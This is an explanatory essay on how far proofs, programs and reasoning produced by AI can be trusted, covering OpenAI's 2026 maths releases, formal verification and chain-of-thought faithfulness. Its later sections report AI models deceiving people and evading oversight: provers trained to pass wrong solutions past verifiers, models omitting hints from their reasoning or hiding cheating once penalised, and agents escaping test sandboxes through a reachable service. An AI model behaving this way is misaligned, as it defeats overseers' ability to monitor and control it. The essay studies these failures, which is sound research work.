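Research proofs take much longer to check, and in August 2026 they began to appear in batches. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model. People prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model then formalised the main results in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on individual chapters and found no confirmed error in any main result.

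The two auditors had taken part in the reviewing and used AI to help write the audit. They also warn that 18 reports do not mean 18 independent reviewers. Lean had already accepted formal versions of all ten main results, so a false theorem was unlikely. The audit is therefore more useful as a record of what happens when people try to read such proofs than as a check for false theorems.

In Chapter 6, on quantum information, an early review by the same two auditors found what looked like a condition stated backwards. The auditors had relied on text that software extracted from the PDF. The text looked perfectly legible, but the software had dropped a bar over one symbol. The formula is about the probability of failure with the bar and the probability of success without it. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it because that formula was not in the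 manuscript.

Two reviewers reported on Chapter 8, which covers Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Neither found an error, but one asked for major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. A formal proof of the theorem doesn't explain those steps. The best support for Chapter 7 came from outside the review, when another researcher proved a stronger theorem about how hard certain problems are to solve approximately. That theorem implies OpenAI's result if the two use matching definitions.

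### 722 manuscripts in October

The October release was far too large for chapter-by-chapter reports. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. Sources count the release differently, partly because the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, which some reports call problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes manuscripts with over 700 pages, which seems to be a mistake.

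OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that is not an error rate, because some of the revisions only clarified a hypothesis or updated a citation, and hardly anyone had read most of the other manuscripts. It is also unclear who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

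Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but with some errors, possibly serious, among the 419 without a Lean proof. Checking those would take one specialist more than eight years at one working week each. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, and only one with a formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would at least have shown readers where to spend their time.

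Some of these manuscripts did not look convincing, although Tao had said of AI's answers that "they will always look convincing". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems and, as an editor, would have binned it. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

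If the same model produces both good and bad prose, bad prose is no better evidence that a proof is wrong than good prose is that it is right. The paper that Lee's colleague gave up on may be correct. But poor legibility makes errors such as a wrong sign harder to find, because readers may stop before they reach them. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, which it called "a serious hallucination". That is very weak evidence without a specific error that a person could confirm, since a chatbot can be as confidently wrong in a review as in a proof.

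### A proof held back for a committee

OpenAI tried the opposite approach with its Yang–Mills proof. Its model had produced an informal version by 9 September and finished the formalisation on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but gave the informal proof only to the committee of five physicists. The physicists wanted "to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, Hindustan Times reported. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on such releases called for its immediate release.

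The physicists published the Lean code in November and the informal proof some time later, after what they called "a good deal of controversy". In their defence, they said they had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. This would be a good argument if the claim had been private too, but OpenAI had already publicised it. Withholding the informal proof therefore kept outsiders from looking for mistakes without preventing anyone from believing the result too soon.

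The delay also made it harder to see what OpenAI had claimed. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that the result does not settle the existence half of the prize problem. The official description accepts a weak kind of existence proof only if the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and the blogger says that OpenAI's proof is of this weak kind. He is hostile and dismissed some of the later material after a quick look, but this objection is specific enough for experts to test by comparing the official description with the Lean statement.

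Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. Such explanations now take little effort to produce, but someone still has to check them against the code.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had proposed standards for AI-assisted work before any of these releases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It warns that automated techniques can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that this applies to formalisations too.

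The declaration asks authors to disclose the tools they used, cite earlier work precisely and provide formal proofs where feasible. Human authors remain solely responsible for correctness. The declaration suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of an AI proof's central arguments, or outside review before submission, and says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. OpenAI's October release followed some of this advice by including Lean proofs for part of the collection and estimates of the computing used, but it made hundreds of unreviewed results public at once.

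profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, accepts much of the declaration's account of what mathematicians value but objects that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than those values. The objection has some force against the rule that credit must go only to people, since a proof is no more certain or illuminating because of who gets credit for it. It has much less force against the rule about responsibility. Someone has to answer questions about a proof and correct it, and a language model that a company has not released cannot do this for outside readers.

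Disclosing the use of AI is probably the easiest recommendation to implement, as Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the working group, told Gizmodo in *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Referees have always saved time by relying on cues about the author, such as a good track record or a sure sense of which steps are hard. With disclosure, they know when those cues are missing and can give AI proofs extra scrutiny, even though a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

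A demand for human descriptions is harder to enforce, because a model can write those too. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates argues that written work will become a less reliable guide to ability, but that seminars and discussions can still reveal whether someone understands an argument. Such discussions would restore some of the evidence that good prose used to provide, but they would not help much with 722 manuscripts that have no human author prepared to defend them in person.

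### Training a model to write checkable proofs

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school-level maths problems whose answers they knew, building on a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. Each round has three steps:

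1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct from a balanced set of right and wrong solutions.
2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

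For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the untrained prover.

The game avoided this. Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the untrained prover's and much more often correct. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was correct about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

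The contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training the prover against a small model had apparently made its mistakes harder for people to spot too.

These two trends alone do not show that legibility helped people find errors. A contractor who accepted everything would score perfectly on correct solutions and zero on incorrect ones. If the training had only made solutions more persuasive, accuracy would also have risen for a helpful prover that was mostly correct and fallen for a sneaky one. Separating the effects requires comparing how often people accept right and wrong solutions from the same prover. The worry about persuasion is realistic, since Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a fact-checking study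 in which explanations from language models made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

Later work has focused on the accuracy lost by training provers to be legible. Kim and Lee split the prover into a solver, which learns only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. On their test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. They note that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor score. They used small, old models and did not test legibility on people.

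The translator counts as faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it changes all the reasoning. This is fine for a reader who only wants to check the answer. The change matters more when people want to know how a system reached its conclusion, as they often do outside mathematics.

### When an accepted proof is likely to be correct

A proof can convince a checker and still be wrong, especially if the checker is much weaker than the author. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with an attack that rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. When the attack succeeded, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. With a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, the attacks stopped working after the first round, at least for as long as the researchers ran them.

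So the hope is justified only if false proofs are harder to make convincing than true ones. Kirchner and colleagues state the ideal version of this condition as two requirements. The helpful prover must always produce a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the verifier must reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind can produce. They prove that these requirements hold exactly when the game has a certain equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. The theorem does not show that training will reach that equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) that the underlying game also has important theoretical limitations.

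Real checkers make mistakes, so the chance that an accepted proof is correct also depends on how many of the attempts are correct, as with the Miller–Rabin test. Suppose a referee accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of flawed ones. If half of a model's attempts are correct, about 95% of the accepted proofs are correct. If the problem is so hard that only 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, the referee accepts 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 flawed ones, so only about 15% of the accepted proofs are correct. For most of the accepted proofs to be correct, the referee would have to be more than 99 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a flawed one.

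This is a good reason for OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Sutherland demands. Readers of an unverified manuscript need to know how often the model's attempts succeed and how OpenAI chose which ones to release. A careful referee's approval is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct if thousands of other attempts failed.

Zhang and colleagues ask what a person with limited time can conclude from checking a few details. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, however capable the prover is, provided that each check has a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. That limit has to come from the task, as it does in their example of multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B. If a model claims that the product is C, we can pick a random list r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes much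 less work than multiplying A by B. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so the chance that ten such checks all miss the error is at most 1 in 1,024. The model has to give C before it receives r, so it can't tailor an error to pass the check.

Another of their examples is a conference schedule. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random finds the violation with probability 1/200, and 200 independent random checks still miss it 37% of the time. An informal proof with one false step is more like the schedule. More checking also makes it more likely that a correct proof is rejected, because a person may misjudge a good step. If this happens in 2% of checks, a correct proof survives 20 checks only about two-thirds of the time.

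A proof assistant's kernel is much more reliable than any reader at rejecting false proofs, because persuasive prose has no effect on it and a false proof gets through only if there is a bug. Nobody knows how often skilled readers accept a convincing mistake in an informal proof. Readers can still make deception harder by waiting until the author has committed to the argument before choosing which steps to question, and by starting with the citations and calculations they would normally skip.

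## Automated reasoning outside mathematics

Persuasive prose does not affect a proof assistant's kernel, because the kernel checks every step by agreed rules and compares the proof with an exact statement. The kernel is also independent of whoever found the proof. Few other kinds of reasoning can be checked with all three advantages. Computer programs come closest, because people write them in formal languages.

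### The case against proving programs correct

Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, held that people can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that formal program verification was bound to fail. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. An author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers then put the argument in their own words, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and each successful use adds to their confidence.

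In this process, readers first select theorems for simplicity. The three computer scientists cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, so readers can attend only to the simplest and most attractive ones. A proof about a program is passed over because it is "long and involved but shallow". They imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody will read that proof, tell a friend about it or borrow an idea from it, so people can only believe it blindly.

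One of their own examples weakens this argument. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third proof then supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. At least one of the first two proofs was invalid, yet motivated experts had failed to find the bad step. A kernel would have rejected a formal version of any invalid proof, even if nobody was interested in reading it.

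De Millo and colleagues had two other objections that do not depend on readers. First, people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification must be informal too. Second, real specifications are long and peculiar, and they keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, with different ones for going uphill and downhill. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof would still hold after a change to even one line of the program.

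Leslie Lamport replied that year in a *Letter to the Editor*. According to a later note on the letter, the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

### Proofs about a model of the machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine, and knowledge of physical processes is always uncertain.

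Many computer scientists were furious. One published letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Barwise reviewed the dispute in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* and described more useful replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if the description of a computer goes down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between the description and the physical machine is very small. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the mathematical AND function, but anyone who rejects verification for this reason would also have to reject mathematical models in physics.

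Barwise thought that Fetzer clearly distinguished a computer from a mathematical model of it, but that his opponents sometimes confused the two. A theorem about a model applies to a computer to the extent that the model fits the computer, and usually no one can prove that it does. Engineers check the fit by testing the model's predictions, as they do with any applied mathematics. Barwise thought that models of programs and computers were better than most, because people had built the machines and understood them well.

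This answers Fetzer's pessimism but accepts his main point. A verified program has an exact statement, agreed rules and an independent checker, but all three concern only the model. The proof's practical value depends on how often real faults lie outside that model.

### Where the faults were

A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof checked in Rocq. The proof shows that if CompCert accepts a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies.

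Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, including the partly verified CompCert, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used their program Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and looked for different results. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers. In CompCert, they found errors in parts that the proof did not cover, but none in the verified part after about six processor-years of testing.

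Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list where later bugs lay. Most concern the boundary between the proof and the outside world:

- **Reading the source.** An unverified early stage applied a naming rule wrongly, so a small test program reserved three bytes of memory where the C standard requires four.
- **Printing the result.** The verified part produces a list of instructions, and ordinary code prints them as text. In one extended version of CompCert, this code printed "nand" as "and". For the binary numbers 1100 and 1010, "and" gives 1000 and "nand" gives 0111. Random testing found the mistake.
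- **Copying memory.** Unverified code expanded a single "copy" command into real instructions. On four families of processors, it tested wrongly whether two registers (the processor's small internal stores) were the same one, and the compiler produced incorrect code without a warning.
- **Describing the processor.** Several formal descriptions failed to mention that an instruction overwrites a certain register.

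The last kind of fault is closest to Fetzer's worry. It did no known harm, because CompCert stored no lasting values in those registers. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that somebody could have added an improvement that stored lasting values there, proved it correct and still produced wrong code. The proof would have relied on an inaccurate model of the processor.

seL4, the central part of an operating system, has a similar history. Its developers finished proving in 2009, using Isabelle, that its C code matched its specification. They found 160 bugs in the C code along the way, of which testing and ordinary use had revealed only 16. That proof assumed that the compiler was correct, which makes CompCert look like the obvious partner. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, disagreed because CompCert's proof uses a different logic and may interpret C differently. He preferred to compile with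 an ordinary compiler and then prove that the particular output matched the source. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, add that both systems still rely on linkers, which join compiled files together, and on firmware and hardware that no one has audited as rigorously.

CompCert now helps to produce software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how the French company Framatome does this:

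1. Engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks, such as adders and switches, joined by signals.
2. A generator turns the diagram into C code.
3. A separate program, the verifier, confirms that the code has the same blocks and connections as the diagram and runs them in a permissible order. If an adder feeds a multiplier, the adder must run first. If neither feeds the other, either order will do.
4. Only if the verifier succeeds does CompCert compile the code.

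The verifier must not share source code with the generator, because a fault in shared code could both cause an error and hide it. The two Lean checkers with the Collatz bug were less strictly independent.

The generated code copies signals constantly, so it relied heavily on a copying step that had no proof. Berard and Kreckel replaced that step with a proved one to make the code faster, and the change also left less to be taken on trust.

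De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never approve a real program. CompCert shows that they were wrong about what people could prove, and it also answers their objection that programs keep changing. Its theorem covers every program the compiler accepts, so an engineer who edits the diagram needs no new proof about compilation. If the compiler itself changes, Rocq rechecks the proof when someone builds the new version from source.

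They were right that the first step stays informal. Framatome's tools can establish that the code matches the diagram, but not that the diagram would shut down a reactor in time. Engineers can investigate that by connecting the generated code to a simulation of the plant, but the simulation's accuracy is also an empirical question. The nuclear industry also requires varied tests of the finished software. Its acceptance of a verified program therefore still depends on a social process, but nobody has to read the long proof.

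### When an AI system writes the proof

These proofs used to take years of expert work, which AI systems have started to reduce. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated working cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean and gave some of the remaining proofs to AI systems. The code belongs to a toolkit that lets one computer show others that it ran a program correctly.

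One function computes how far to shrink a problem in each round. It returns the smallest of three limits: a fixed cap, the distance to the final size and, if more data will join later, the distance to the size at which it joins. For example, if the current size is 10, the cap is 4, the final size is 3 and more data joins at size 8, the limits are 4, 7 and 2, so the function returns 2.

Two theorems about this function had only `sorry` in place of a proof. The first is that the result never exceeds the cap, and the second is that the result never exceeds the distance to the final size. In February 2026 the AI prover Aleph proved both, and Lean's kernel accepted the proofs.

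The second theorem covers less than its description in words, because the Lean statement applies only when no more data will join. It therefore does not cover the example above. The function respects the limit in that case too, and the proof would be easy, but a reader who relied on the description would think it had already been proved. The proofs are also about the Lean translation of the function, so anyone who relies on them must trust the translator. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis which found that this translator's output differs in meaning from some kinds of Rust code, and they tried to avoid those kinds.

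Klaus and colleagues found that the AI provers did well on simple arithmetic and on splitting a function into cases. People still chose the specifications and found the loop invariants, which are facts that remain true each time a program repeats a step. The researchers warn that their data set is small, and provers have probably improved since.

In a larger example from the same year, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used Claude to produce lean-zip, a version of a common file-compression program, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan, who later shortened the Collatz exploit, had an AI agent attack lean-zip with more than 100 million test runs. He reported one fault in the Lean runtime, the software on which compiled Lean programs run, and another in code for reading archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. As with CompCert,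 the reported faults were outside the proved code, but here an AI system wrote most of the program and the proof.

### Reasoning in words

Most reasoning by AI systems ends in a conclusion stated in ordinary language rather than a theorem or a program. The AI agents described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* worked on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. Lean could check some of the theory, but not whether an equation describes a real catalyst or whether an experiment is worth doing. A fresh agent reviewed every result, but a second copy of a model is hardly an independent checker, because it is likely to miss many of the same errors as the first.

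Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an informal proof, but readers have to use it differently. Readers can check whether the steps of a mathematical proof establish the theorem, so the proof does not have to describe how its author found it. If a model recommends rejecting a loan application, however, no list of steps guarantees that the recommendation is right. Readers therefore treat the stated reasons as evidence of what the recommendation was based on, which works only if those reasons actually influenced it.

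In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit is 5, together giving 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. The mismatch does not matter for a sum, which anyone can check, but it would matter for a decision that is harder to check, such as whether to approve a loan.

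Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

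Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when it left out the hint and about 1,440 when it acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

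A hint is artificial, and a model can follow one without much reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used ordinary questions instead. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models regularly answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time, apparently because they were biased towards saying yes. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These answers are easy to check without relying on the model's reasoning, because they cannot both be yes, but most questions people ask a model cannot be checked this way.

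Other experiments show that stated reasoning can still be useful evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitoring model caught 95% of another model's attempts to cheat on programming tasks when it could read that model's chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often kept cheating and stopped writing about it. So a chain of thought is better evidence when the model hasn't been trained to make it look good.

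Trust in a model's chain of thought also depends on whether the model can disguise its reasoning on demand. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to write, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its final answers but only 2.7% in its chain of thought. This makes deliberate disguise less likely, but it does not rule out the omissions in the hint experiments, because a model can leave something out without being able to control its reasoning.

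OpenAI said in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking had little ability to control its chain of thought, and took this as a sign that monitoring still worked. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the reward system in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview. Such exposure could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. Neither statement establishes how faithful the reasoning of later models is. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the measurements, because companies often show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

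The evidence supports treating a chain of thought as a useful but fallible record of how a model reached its answer. Reading it can reveal a bad reason that nobody would have found otherwise, but finding no bad reason does little to show that the model's reasoning was sound.

### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to avoid relying on such statements by requiring proofs about what AI systems will do. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts, which resemble what made trust possible in mathematics:

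- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes, and
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI system can remain opaque, just as a language model that writes Lean proofs can. For example, an untrusted model might produce a plan for running a power grid together with a proof that no line will overload, and a small checker could reject the plan if the proof failed.

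People have already proved limited properties of neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 small networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their program, Reluplex, could prove that a network never gives a certain kind of advice anywhere in a range of positions and speeds, which testing could not do because it can't cover every point in the range. But each network had only 300 of the units that make verification difficult, and current language models are vastly larger. The property also has to be stated exactly, as in "do not recommend a sharp left turn when the other aircraft is here." A rule such as "do not mislead the user" is not exact enough to prove this way.

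The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is correct. For example, suppose a robot vehicle travelling at 12 metres per second must stop within 15 metres. If its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 metres, so we can prove that it stops in time. On a wet road the brakes may slow it only half as quickly, and it then needs 24 metres. The proof is still valid, but it rests on a false assumption about the road. Barwise made the same point about programs, but people built the computer and can describe it well, whereas no one has a comparable description of a city or a patient's body.

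The gap between a formal model and the real system matters more when an adversary is looking for it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated test environments by exploiting a service they could reach from inside. A proof that the isolation software worked as specified would have prevented this only if the model of the network had included that service and its weakness. Agents searching for a way out can find the facts that a model omits, much as an automated search for proofs finds bugs in a proof assistant's kernel.

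Supporters reasonably reply that a world model can include uncertainty, for example by allowing any braking rate between 3 and 7. The proof would then fail at 12 metres per second, and the vehicle would have to slow to about 9. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, cautious system when they disagree. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can find and challenge them more easily than those behind a system that has only passed a lot of tests.

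These replies work well where the model is small and the specification clear, as with brakes, power grids and the software that isolates an agent. For a general assistant that talks to people, a model that allows for enough uncertainty may make it impossible to prove anything useful, while narrower assumptions may leave out what matters. Formal guarantees therefore look promising for limiting what particular machines and programs can do, but they do not yet offer a believable way to certify that an AI system's advice is good.

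### Three answers about one dose

Suppose a hospital sets a single dose of a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 milligrams. A theorem, a program and a recommendation can all be about this dose.

| | Exact statement | Agreed rules | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula never gives more than 1,000 mg | Yes | Yes | A kernel |
| The pump's program follows the formula | Yes, once someone writes the specification | Yes, for a model of the processor | A kernel, with tests of the pump itself |
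| This patient should have the drug | No | Only in part | None for the whole judgement |

The theorem is that the smaller of 15w and 1,000 is at most 1,000 for every weight w. A kernel can check this instantly, and nobody needs to know who proved it.

Suppose the program stores the rate as 1,500 hundredths of a milligram per kilogram and uses numbers that start again from 0 after 65,535. For a patient of 70 kilograms, 1,500 × 70 = 105,000, but the processor stores 105,000 − 65,536 = 39,464. The program divides by 100 and delivers 394 milligrams instead of the maximum of 1,000. A proof that the dose never exceeds the maximum would still succeed, because 394 is below it. A better specification requires the program's answer to equal the formula's for every whole weight from 1 to 300 kilograms, and an attempt to prove this would expose the fault. Even this proof would not prevent a wrong dose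 if a nurse typed 7 instead of 70.

Suppose an AI model recommends a drug because the patient has a bacterial infection, a laboratory test shows that the drug kills the bacteria, and the records mention no allergy. A doctor can check the test result, the records and any arithmetic. But there is no agreed rule for deciding from these facts that the drug is the best choice for this patient, and two good doctors might disagree.

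The doctor also cannot assume that the three reasons produced the recommendation. One check is to change the test result so that the bacteria resist the drug, then ask again. If the model still recommends the drug, the test result probably did not matter, even though the model gave it as a reason. If the recommendation changes, the test result did matter, but something the model left out may have mattered too. In either case, the hospital still needs a trial comparing what happens to patients with and without the model's advice to find out whether the advice is good. A successful trial would justify relying on the model for similar patients, just as a good record justifies relying on a weather forecaster.

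The hospital could also place the verified program between the model and the pump. No recommendation could then lead to a dose above 1,000 milligrams. But if the model chose the wrong drug, the program would calculate the dose of that drug correctly and the pump would deliver it.
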